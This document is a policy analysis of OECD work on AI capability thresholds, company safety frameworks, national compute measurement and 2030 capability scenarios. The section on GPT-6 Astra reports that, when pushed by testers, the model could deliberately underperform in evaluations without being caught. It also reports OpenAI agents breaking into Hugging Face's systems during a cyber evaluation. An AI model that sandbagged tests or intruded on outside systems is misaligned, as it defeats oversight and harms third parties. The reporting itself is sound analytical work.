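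The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, also leaves signatories to define their own risk levels. Both arrangements give compute the limited role that most experts in the survey favoured. But they leave the more important thresholds to the companies, the option the experts liked least, and fining companies for breaking their commitments gives them a reason to make weaker ones.

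### How companies have used their thresholds

According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first company framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that most such frameworks rely on capability thresholds.

Companies have tended to act before they were sure that a model had crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. OpenAI also released models with added safeguards as a precaution, against biological risk that July and against cyberattacks in February 2026.

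Two events in 2026 were harder tests:

| | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" | Anthropic rewrites its policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the threshold? | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who verified it? | OpenAI, with some outside testing | Anthropic, with outside review in limited cases |
| Who heard about it? | The public, a day after OpenAI's first warning sign | The public, when the new policy came out |
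| Did work stop? | Partly, for several weeks | No, and the promise to stop was dropped |

### GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and promised to work with government agencies on testing. OpenAI did not describe any formal notice to a regulator.

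OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous model and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the computer.

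Outside evidence is consistent with this. Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor. Neither model solved any in the hardest category. Irregular measured Astra's capabilities, but OpenAI decided whether they warranted a Critical rating. The definition of Critical requires success against "many" systems without specifying a number, so an auditor could accept every test result and still disagree with the rating.

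A future model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. The testers had instructed Astra to do this, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that it follows safety rules better than its predecessor.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. The general version has to refuse harmful requests, and in OpenAI's tests it refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model's refusals (1 - 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI also has other defences, including classifiers that look for misuse. Axios' *OpenAI to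 limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the restrictions may also interrupt legitimate users' work by mistake.

Crossing the threshold directly paused only the internal work that broke the stricter rules. An accident in July stopped more work. During a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back a larger training run until 28 August, when its new security requirements were in place.

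OpenAI also began changing the rules while Astra was approaching the limit, Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, so the changes did not only make things easier for the company, but no outsider had to approve them.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a second model rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI thus treats even its highest level as a capability threshold, while the scientists who signed the IDAIS statement wanted a red line at nearly the same level.

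### Anthropic's new scaling policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. According to Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

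Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, who write for GovAI, the institute where the survey's lead author worked, point out that the policy already had an escape clause. In the 2023 version, the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, but the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protections. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and concluded that it is better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company would break.

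They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They add that a pause would have strongly signaled that the risks were serious, and that a report justifying a model's release while acknowledging that its risks are unacceptable is unlikely to get the same reaction.

Anthropic also argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The survey's respondents had strongly agreed that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold, and Anthropic acknowledged that its own rules had created this incentive. The same problem arises whenever developers measure their own models against thresholds that are burdensome to cross. Weakening the consequences reduces the incentive but also the protection, while independent measurement would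 reduce the incentive without weakening the protection.

The new policy requires only limited outside review. Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months, covering internal models when they could pose significantly greater risks than public ones. An independent reviewer must examine a report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a lot of information from the published version. Another outside party checks each year whether the company followed its main procedures.

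Anthropic kept its existing safeguards for chemical and biological weapons. It removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, so part of the consensus described in Paris lasted about a year. It also removed a threshold for models that could do the job of an entry-level AI researcher. The remaining threshold for AI research applies to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July. The experts had wanted regular updates, but probably not by the company alone.

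### Proposals for shared thresholds

Common thresholds would weaken Anthropic's argument about competitors. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a method for setting thresholds that starts from the expected harm of misuse and works back to the capabilities that would cause it. They suggest a minimum threshold for cyberattacks but say the data are too scarce to set one for biological weapons. For automated AI research, they propose a threshold based on how much AI speeds up progress, as some companies already do.

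In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that companies agree on capability limits and show that they have adequate safeguards before a model passes each one. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek trade-press report, the limits would rest mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is roughly as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

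A perplexity threshold would not become outdated in the same way as a compute threshold, because a better algorithm improves the perplexity score even when compute stays the same. But Hooker's main objection, that dangerous abilities are hard to predict, still applies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the scores that OpenAI has published, so the proposal does not yet meet the experts' strongest demand. OpenAI also left open who would enforce the limits.

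OpenAI and Anthropic have also each chosen to slow down without a shared rule, and either could reverse its decision. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra while it worked to meet its own safety standards, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks.

### Whether the OECD influenced any of this

No law, code or standard appears to cite the OECD's survey. By itself, this is weak evidence that the survey had little influence, since statutes rarely cite research. OpenAI did not mention the OECD in its August and September posts on Astra, and neither did Williams and Freund in their account of Anthropic's rewrite.

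The survey began in September 2024, so it could not have influenced the first frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI or the US executive order, all from 2023, or the EU AI Act, completed in June 2024. Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU's rules, so the main influence probably ran from companies to governments.

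The OECD's definition of an AI system has influenced legislation more clearly than its work on thresholds. The AI Act and the California law both describe AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The OECD had published almost the same wording earlier, so the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Its work on thresholds contains no number or formula that a legislator could have copied.

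The EU code of practice is the most plausible case of influence. Its drafters worked on it from autumn 2024 to July 2025, and Jan Brauner of the AI Office spoke at the Paris session where Perset presented the survey. The code resembles the survey's results in combining compute and capability thresholds. But Heim and Koessler had recommended much the same combination before the survey began, so the drafters could have got the idea elsewhere.

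Survey respondents wanted a broad panel to set thresholds and accredited third parties to check them. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic still set their own thresholds and decided for themselves whether their models had crossed them.

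## How the OECD measures national AI compute and what the figures are used for

Besides training compute thresholds, which apply to individual models, the OECD studies the compute of whole countries, meaning which AI chips they have, where the chips are and who can use them. It does this because a country's companies and universities need access to many chips to train an advanced model or serve one to many users. A government can publish an AI strategy with plans for hospitals and factories without knowing whether it has the computers to carry them out.

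When the OECD started this work, many governments knew neither what compute they had nor what they needed, according to the OECD's *Measuring compute capacity*. The Tony Blair Institute also benchmarks national compute, and its *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) describes the institute's 2023 report as the first to do so globally. The 2024 edition reports that 60% of installed servers are in Europe and North America, which have 17% of the world's population. Most servers do ordinary work such as hosting websites, so this figure is only a rough guide to who can train an AI model.

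### The 2023 blueprint

The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) is a guide for governments that want a national compute plan. The Secretariat wrote it with a separate expert group on compute and climate, and Heim, who later defended compute thresholds, contributed. The group's co-chairs were a vice-president of Nvidia, a co-founder of Anthropic and a British official. Nvidia is the leading seller of AI chips, so it gains if governments decide they need more. But the blueprint also says that less powerful hardware can be valuable, such as a good laptop for a student or junior researcher.

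A government should establish how much AI compute its country has, how much it needs, and how it compares with other countries. The OECD groups the details under three headings.

"Capacity" covers supply and demand, now and in the future. Officials would list the computing resources in public facilities, commercial clouds and connected devices, then find out which industries and researchers need them. "Effectiveness" covers whether people can use what exists. A country may own an excellent machine that few of its engineers know how to run, or that its universities cannot afford to use. "Resilience" covers where the machines are, who owns them, whether chip supplies would withstand a shock, and how much energy and water the machines use.

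How much compute a country needs depends on what it wants to do. The OECD distinguishes "scaling up", which means building a few large systems to train the most complex models, from "scaling out", which means building many small ones to give more people access. Thailand and Indonesia have scaled out by putting small clusters in universities. The OECD's blueprint gives governments questions to answer but no formula for calculating their needs. The expert group could not define a single unit that would cover all AI compute.

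It is also unclear what counts as a country's own compute. If a French hospital rents chips in an Irish data centre owned by an American company, the compute could be counted as French, Irish or American. The OECD leaves governments to decide whether compute that is abroad or foreign-owned counts as domestic.

The biggest obstacle to measurement is that a handful of companies hold most of the data and often treat it as a trade secret. One large cloud provider, which did not want to be named, told the OECD that its business customers spent 7% to 10% of their computing budgets on AI. Users often know little about their own AI compute. Of the 118 people who completed the expert group's survey, 27% said they measured their AI compute capacity and 31% said they had no way of measuring it.

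### Why counting machines can mislead

The blueprint shows how much the choice of measure matters with figures from the Top500, which lists the world's fastest supercomputers. Scientists mainly use these machines for research. In November 2022 China had 32% of the machines on the list, the United States 25% and Japan 6%. By total performance, the United States had 44%, Japan 13% and China 11%. Japan had 31 machines and China 162, so the average Japanese machine was about six times as powerful as the average Chinese one.

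Adding up performance can also mislead because, as the OECD points out, a single job cannot run across several supercomputers. Ten small machines are therefore not equivalent to one large machine with the same total speed. Owners submit their machines to the list voluntarily, so a country whose best machines are not submitted will look weaker than it is. The list also does not separate machines suited to AI from the rest.

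### Counting cloud regions

The OECD's later method uses only information that cloud companies already make available. Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, a working paper by OECD staff and outside researchers. They count cloud regions, the areas in which a provider groups its data centres. They record which AI chips customers can rent in each region and assign the region to the country where it is located.

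The method covers only the public cloud, meaning computing services that anyone can rent. This is the compute most accessible to small companies, universities and public agencies, according to *The geography of AI compute*, an OECD blog post about the paper. The researchers chose nine providers that together account for more than 70% of global public cloud spending. OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country*, a trade-press summary, lists them as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, OVH, Hetzner and Exoscale.

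The OECD has since automated the count. According to the OECD's *AI compute*, its page on the current method, software now queries seven providers directly: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Exoscale. The unit is now the "availability zone", a part of a region that may contain one or more data centres. The OECD sorts chips into four tiers:

| Tier | Train models | Fine-tune models | Run models | Examples |
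|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nvidia A100, H100 and B300; Amazon Trainium2 |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Nvidia V100, A10 and L4 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | Nvidia T4; Amazon Inferentia |
| 4 | No | No | No | Nvidia P100 and P40 |

The OECD assigns each zone the tier of the best AI chip available there, however few it has. It puts the many zones with no AI chips in a separate category.

These tiers reflect what people currently expect of a chip. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its leading language model in 2020, on V100s, which the OECD now considers unsuitable for training. In 2017, researchers at Google trained the first transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots, on eight P100s, which the OECD now rates as having no AI capability. The ratings are reasonable for models of today's size. But if the OECD keeps moving chips down the tiers as models grow, a country that keeps all its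 machines could still lose its status as a place to train AI.

The line between training and running models is also less clear than the table suggests. A model with 120 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 240 gigabytes. A T4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take at least 15 of them. Newer models also use much more compute when they answer, and *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) notes that recent progress in reasoning has depended on scaling up this compute. A country with only Tier 3 chips can run a small translation model but would probably struggle to offer the best current models to the public.

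### What the pilot found

The country totals in the OECD's 2025 post come from a pilot study in 2023, which covered six providers. It found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, and 101 of those regions were in OECD countries. The 38 OECD members divided as follows:

- 13 hosted chips suitable for both training and running advanced AI;
- 4 hosted chips suitable for running models but not for training large ones;
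- the other 21 hosted no public cloud compute for AI.

In a related study, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins call these groups the "Compute North", the "Compute South" and the "Compute Desert". The names are a little misleading, since more than half of the OECD's members, most of which are rich, were in the "Compute Desert". A company in such a country can still rent chips abroad, so it may not notice the lack of them at home.

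OODA Loop reports that the United States and China host nearly half of all AI-ready cloud regions, but elsewhere in the same article it gives that share for all public cloud regions, with or without AI chips. In either case, capacity is probably more concentrated than that, because each region counts once regardless of size and the largest clusters tend to be in those two countries.

The working paper came out two years after the pilot began. More recently, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that large-scale compute was still concentrated in a few countries.

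The pilot figures and the automated data are not directly comparable. One region can contain several zones, so the new totals may be higher even if nobody has built anything. Huawei was one of the six companies in the pilot, but the OECD has not yet added it to the automated data. A country whose only AI chips are in a Huawei region would therefore appear to have lost all its compute.

### Two countries with the same count

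The OECD acknowledges that its method shows whether a type of chip is available in a place but not how many there are. The table compares two invented countries, each with two cloud regions. An H100 has a top speed of about 990 trillion operations per second, compared with 312 trillion for an A100. The last row assumes that the chips run at 40% of top speed.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
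| Regions with Tier 1 chips | 2 | 2 |
| Chips in each region | 1,000 A100s | 50,000 H100s |
| Time for one region to perform 10²⁵ operations | 927 days | 6 days |

The two countries would look the same in the OECD's data. But a company could train a model above the EU's compute threshold within a week in Country B, while the same training run would take two and a half years in Country A, and the model would be out of date before it was finished. If a provider opened a third small region in Country A, that country would move ahead of Country B in the count.

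One of the OECD's indicators, the share of a country's zones in each tier, can be even more misleading. A country with a single zone that offers a few A100s has 100% of its zones in Tier 1, while a country with 50 zones, 30 of them with large numbers of H100s, has only 60%.

Electricity data would help in comparing countries' compute. An A100 uses up to 400 watts and an H100 up to 700, so the chips in one region would need about 0.4 megawatts in Country A and 35 megawatts in Country B. These figures would still understate the gap, because newer chips do more calculations per watt. They also wouldn't show whether a data centre is training AI or storing files. The OECD plans to add energy use and data centre capacity to its figures, which would probably improve them more than adding more providers.

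### What the count leaves out

Many of the machines most relevant to advanced AI are outside the public cloud. Companies such as Meta and Google train models in data centres they own. Lehdonvirta and colleagues left out private clusters like these because companies publish little about them. They also left out government supercomputers, including Slovenia's national network for researchers, which the blueprint describes. The count is therefore a better guide to what a start-up can rent than to a country's total computing capacity.

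Even within the public cloud, the working paper covers only nine providers, which leaves out up to 30% of spending. Some of the missing companies specialise in AI. CoreWeave, for example, rents out large clusters of Nvidia chips, and the OECD has not yet added it.

The gaps are acceptable because anyone can check the method at low cost. The blueprint was much more ambitious, but a government would need data that nobody publishes to answer all of its questions. The cloud data show roughly how a country compares with others, which is one of the blueprint's three main questions. The other two, how much compute a country has and how much it needs, remain unanswered.

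### What governments can use the figures for

Governments have at least four uses for compute figures, and each needs different information:

| Use | What the cloud data show | What mostly only companies know |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial policy | Whether companies can rent suitable chips in the country | How many chips there are and how many are free |
| Sovereignty | Where the chips are | Who could cut off access, and under what contract |
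| Closing divides | Which countries have no AI chips in the public cloud | Which customers get the chips and what they pay |
| Oversight of advanced AI | Which governments have a provider to regulate | Who is training a model, and how large it is |

For industrial policy, the data help governments spot obvious gaps. A government that finds no provider offers Tier 1 chips in its territory can ask why, and the answer may be expensive electricity or slow planning permission. But building a training centre may not be the right response. The blueprint notes that running a model usually takes more compute over its lifetime than training it, because people use it repeatedly. A small country might benefit more from cheap access to chips that run existing models. The OECD warns against treating the results as a definitive measure of success, since a government could reasonably choose to rent capacity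 abroad.

Many governments are building AI infrastructure. According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the American think tank CNAS, 59% of the government-backed "sovereign AI" projects it tracks are infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers. Governments announced more of these infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

Sovereignty is harder to measure because it depends on more than location. Hawkins and colleagues look at where the compute is, which country's companies run it, and which country's companies made the chips. Of the seven providers in the OECD's automated data, six are American or Chinese. A government can inspect a data centre on its territory or enforce its laws there, but a 2018 US law allows American authorities to demand data that American cloud companies hold abroad.

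Access to chips can also depend on export controls. The OECD's list of Tier 1 chips includes the A800, which Nvidia designed for China after the United States restricted exports of the A100 in 2022. A year later the United States restricted the A800 too. Even a government that owned every data centre in its country could therefore depend on another government for the next generation of chips.

The OECD uses "compute divide" for gaps both between and within countries, where the gap is mainly between companies and universities. The cloud data cover only the gap between countries. A university in the "Compute North" may be unable to afford the thousands of H100s located nearby. When the blueprint's survey asked people for the main barrier to getting AI compute, 44% named cost, 20% expertise and 13% availability. The survey was small and open to anyone who knew about the subject, so the exact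 percentages mean little. Still, relatively few respondents put availability first, and the OECD has chosen to measure it, probably because it is the easiest barrier to observe from outside.

### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD said in 2025 that the cloud data could contribute to a new index of national AI capabilities. The OECD (2026) published the technical paper for this OECD.AI Index in February. The index combines 28 indicators to show how far member countries have carried out the five recommendations for governments in the AI Principles. One recommendation calls for an AI ecosystem that includes digital infrastructure, which in principle covers compute.

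Combining indicators can hide the weaknesses of each one. An indicator based on the presence of chips would give Country A and Country B the same score, and a reader who saw only the combined result would not know how much their capacity differed. A high score for skills could also make up for having no chips. That may be acceptable in a broad policy review, which is the index's purpose, but the index would be a poor basis for deciding where to build a data centre or judging which countries could train a dangerous model.

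### Cloud providers as reporting points

Oversight of advanced AI is the use furthest from the OECD's original economic purpose. It relates to the comparison between compute providers and banks that a member of the Expert Group made in June 2024. The member raised it only as a question, according to the OECD summary, and the OECD does not appear to have adopted it as policy.

The idea has some appeal because a provider already has the figures needed to estimate training compute. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 30 days and runs them at 40% of their top speed:

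20,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is twice the EU's threshold. From the bill, the provider knows the number of chips and the dates, and it can usually measure how heavily the chips were used. Before the run ends, it could tell a regulator who the customer is, even if the developer says nothing.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal rested partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked a year later.

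A reporting duty would miss some cases and flag many harmless ones. The same 20,000 chips could be answering millions of customers' questions instead of training a model, and the provider may not be able to tell which without looking more closely at the customer's work. Such inspection would worry a bank or hospital that rents chips to process private data. A customer could also avoid a report by dividing the run equally among three providers, so that each saw about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold. Splitting a run this way is slow and awkward because the chips exchange data constantly, but developers are getting better at training across several sites. To catch the split, a regulator would have to set a lower reporting limit and compare the providers' reports.

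Providers also have a financial reason to overlook problems, since a customer with 20,000 chips brings in a lot of money. Banks have a similar incentive, and governments deal with it by imposing legal duties and heavy fines. The comparison with banks fails for a company such as Google, which trains its advanced models on its own chips. Google would be reporting on itself, so a government would need inspectors or some other outside check.

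The OECD's data can only help a government find out whether there is a provider in its territory to regulate. By the pilot's count, 21 of the 38 members had no public cloud chips for AI and would have had to rely on reports from other countries. Even the 13 members with chips suitable for training would need the providers' records to know whether anyone was using the chips to train an advanced model.

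## Measuring AI capabilities and projecting them to 2030

The OECD measures what AI can do with its AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that compare AI with human abilities. It released them on 3 June 2025, according to its *From PISA to AI*. A team in the OECD's education research centre, separate from the AI division and the foresight unit, developed the indicators. The team mainly wanted to know which skills people will need as AI improves, rather than which AI systems are dangerous.

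| Ability | What AI has to do | Level in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Understand and produce language in text and speech | 3 |
| Social interaction | Notice social cues and respond to them, including in groups | 2 |
| Problem solving | Combine different kinds of information over many steps | 2 |
| Creativity | Make new and valuable things, and judge how good they are | 3 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | Check its own reasoning and know how sure to be | 2 |
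| Knowledge, learning and memory | Acquire, organise and recall information | 3 |
| Vision | Interpret complex scenes in varied conditions | 3 |
| Physical manipulation | Handle objects and adjust its movements | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | Act independently in a natural environment | 2 |

The OECD used broad abilities for two reasons. A modern economy has thousands of work tasks, and most mix several skills, so a list of tasks that AI can do is hard to interpret. Human abilities also change slowly, while AI developers often master a new benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) within a year or two.

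### How evidence places AI on a level

Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers solved problems, such as retrieving information with Google Search. At level 5, AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. AI's rating is the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably.

The ratings describe the whole field, including language models, robots and older rule-based programs. No single system needs to have all nine ratings.

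The OECD rated AI abilities using formal tests where they existed, along with competitions and studies of individual systems. Language and vision have decades of tests, but social interaction and creativity have few, so experts filled the gaps with judgement. The technical report had 32 expert authors and 25 reviewers, according to the OECD summary. The OECD warns that many researchers may disagree with its ratings or with how it divided abilities into levels.

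The scales also use different human baselines; some compare AI with an average person and others with an expert. The OECD suggests that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for artificial general intelligence. A claim to have reached that benchmark would depend on the top levels, where formal tests are scarcest and the human baseline varies from scale to scale.

### One scale, level by level

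Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The OECD breaks it down into critical thinking, picking out relevant information, and calibration, or knowing how likely one is to be right. When a well-calibrated system gives 100 answers with 90% confidence in each, about 90 are correct. If a system gets only 60 right at that confidence, its users will trust it too much.

The OECD's scenarios for 2030 show in practical terms what the levels mean, though less precisely than the formal definitions:

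| Level | What AI can do | When the OECD places AI there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only what researchers consider solved | Before late 2024 |
| 2 | Reason step by step, but drift off course on long tasks | Late 2024 |
| 3 | Correct itself well enough to finish clearly defined tasks that take a person hours or days | 2030, if progress slows |
| 4 | Stay on course through digital projects that take a person about a month | 2030, if progress continues |
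| 5 | Work towards broad goals and revise them when circumstances change | 2030, if progress accelerates |

At level 3, people define the task and review important decisions. At level 4, they set a direction and some limits, and the system makes most of the remaining decisions.

### What scales of human ability can miss

None of the nine scales directly measures whether AI can break into a computer network, help someone make a weapon or deceive its testers, which are the kinds of skills that capability thresholds target. A system could be dangerous in one of these areas and still have a modest rating on every scale.

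The reliability rule makes this more likely. A system that breaks into a well-defended network in one attempt out of 20 would earn little credit on a scale because it is unreliable, but an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts with it is almost certain to get in.

Speed and scale don't raise a rating either. AI that does level 3 work 1,000 times faster than a person is still rated level 3, although the speed may be the main reason to worry about it.

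The OECD partly answers this by distinguishing AI that does human tasks faster or more accurately from AI that does things no person can, and says it may extend the scales to cover the second kind. A better defence is that the team built the indicators for decisions about work and education, where reliability is the right test because an employer does not want an accountant who is right one time in 20. A government worried about cyberattacks needs different tests, and it would be a mistake to treat a low rating as evidence of safety.

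### Ratings that go out of date

The OECD finalised the ratings in November 2024, so they were seven months old when it published them. It planned a first update for early 2026, a monthly survey of experts, and work on new tests from 2027. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* lists keeping the indicators up to date as one of the team's two priorities for 2026, but the OECD does not appear to have published revised ratings.

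The OECD has started to build on the indicators. Its paper on exposure to AI (OECD, 2026) compares AI's abilities with those each occupation requires. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the result is an "AI Capability Gap Index". Current AI is closest to what routine administrative jobs require and furthest from jobs that depend on judgement, personal understanding and responsibility. If the AI ratings behind such an index are too low, the gaps will look too wide, and governments will think some jobs are safer than they are.

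### The evidence behind the 2030 scenarios

The scenario paper appeared on 3 February 2026 and uses evidence up to October 2025. Hamish Hobbs, who chose the material for the Expert Group's 2023 scenarios, drafted it with colleagues from the foresight unit and the AI division. They interviewed nine experts, eight from universities and one from the UK's AI Security Institute. Interviewing no one from AI companies avoids a conflict of interest but leaves out people who know the unreleased models. The Expert Group then reviewed the scenarios.

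The OECD first considered whether developers can keep making training runs bigger. It reports that the compute used for leading models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010, and cites an estimate that this trend can last until 2030, which would allow a run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's. Such a run might need about 6 gigawatts of power, almost a third of what all US data centres used when the estimate was made. Around 2030, limited power supply would probably start to slow this growth, and shortages of chips and data could follow.

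Data is already a constraint because the amount of text on the web grows more slowly than the training sets of leading models. Developers are adding video and audio to those sets and generating problems with answers that a computer can check. Such problems work well for mathematics and programming, so those skills should improve fastest. One of the paper's main uncertainties is whether the reasoning that models learn this way carries over to problems without a checkable answer.

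Better algorithms add to the effect of more compute. From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a gain of 2.8 times a year. Combined with four times as much compute, that gives:

4 × 2.8 ≈ 11 times more effective compute a year

If compute stopped growing, better algorithms alone could still provide the 2.8. Some researchers doubt this because several of the most important innovations bring large gains only in very large models.

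There were also signs that progress was weakening. Users on a public ranking site did not prefer GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at the time, to GPT-4o, although GPT-4.5 cost $150 per million output tokens and GPT-4o cost $10. They did not prefer GPT-5 to GPT-4o either, although GPT-5 scored 99.6% on a high-school mathematics competition and GPT-4o scored 42%. Most people do not ask chatbots competition questions, so they may not notice this kind of progress. Many users also disliked GPT-5's more formal tone.

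The case for acceleration depends partly on AI helping to build better AI, and the evidence for this was mixed. In trials at three companies, programmers with AI assistants completed 26% more tasks. In another trial, experienced developers working in their own area of expertise took about 20% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster.

### Four scenarios

The OECD concluded that it could not rule out any of four paths, and scored each on the nine scales:

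| Ability | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
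| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 would be much like those of 2025. They would do short tasks well but still make things up, and people would have to give them detailed instructions and check the results. The OECD compares this with passenger aircraft, whose speeds stopped rising around 1960. Companies would still find new uses for the existing models, so the effects on the economy could keep growing.

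If progress slows, AI becomes a useful assistant that can use a computer and reason like a researcher in structured fields such as mathematics, but it still learns little after deployment. The slowdown would resemble the one in antibiotics, where researchers made the easy discoveries first.

If progress continues, AI can carry out many professional projects in a purely digital environment. In this scenario, databases and regular retraining partly make up for its weak memory, and robots begin to manage some complex tasks outside factories and warehouses.

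If progress accelerates, AI matches people on most or all cognitive tasks and keeps learning on the job. Robots improve quickly but still mostly lag behind people.

These paths assume that the different abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. The OECD relaxes that assumption in eight variants. In "Forgetful AI", memory lags behind, while "Digital-Only AI" performs well on a computer but has very limited physical abilities. Two other variants cover artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The variants partly address a 2025 complaint from Expert Group members that the scenarios varied along only one dimension. However, they change only AI's capabilities, not whether it does what people want.

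### Four scenarios without probabilities

In March 2025, the group intended to assess how likely each scenario was. But the published paper gives no probabilities, because the OECD considered the uncertainty too great.

Readers may assume the four scenarios are equally likely because they are similar in length. An official who gives each one 25% assigns a 50% chance to the two extremes, in which progress stalls or accelerates. The interviewed experts mostly expected something between "slows" and "continues", although they all thought a wide range of outcomes was possible. Readers who skip the chapter on plausibility will probably miss the experts' view.

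The OECD defends its decision not to assign probabilities to the scenarios by saying that the experts had little confidence in their own forecasts and that governments should prepare for the full range. An exact probability such as 35% could also suggest more knowledge than anyone has. However, the OECD could have reported how many of the nine experts leaned towards each scenario, which would have given readers some guidance without turning the scenarios into forecasts.

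### The arithmetic of task lengths

The OECD also estimated how long a task AI could complete in 2030. It used data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures how long human experts need for various tasks, then finds the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. For software engineering, the OECD started from 137 minutes, with a doubling every seven months:

| Scenario | Assumption about doubling | Software task in mid-2030 |
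|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Continues | Every doubling takes seven months | 24 days |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month |

The "continues" figure is easy to reproduce. There is time for about eight doublings before mid-2030:

137 minutes × 2⁸ ≈ 35,000 minutes ≈ 24 days

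These days are 24 hours long, though, and METR counts the time people spend working. At eight hours a day, 35,000 minutes is about 73 working days, or well over three months. The OECD stops its projections at 43,830 minutes. It calls this roughly a month, but it is more than four months of full-time work. Readers who picture a normal working month will therefore underestimate how much AI could do in the faster scenarios.

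The "accelerates" calculation assumes that each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before, so doublings take 7 months, then 6.3, then 5.7 and so on. Even an infinite number of them would take only 70 months. The formula therefore predicts tasks of unlimited length in less than six years, a result that reflects the formula more than AI progress. The OECD calls the 10% "relatively arbitrary". With 30%, the scenario would arrive in 2027, and with 3%, in 2034.

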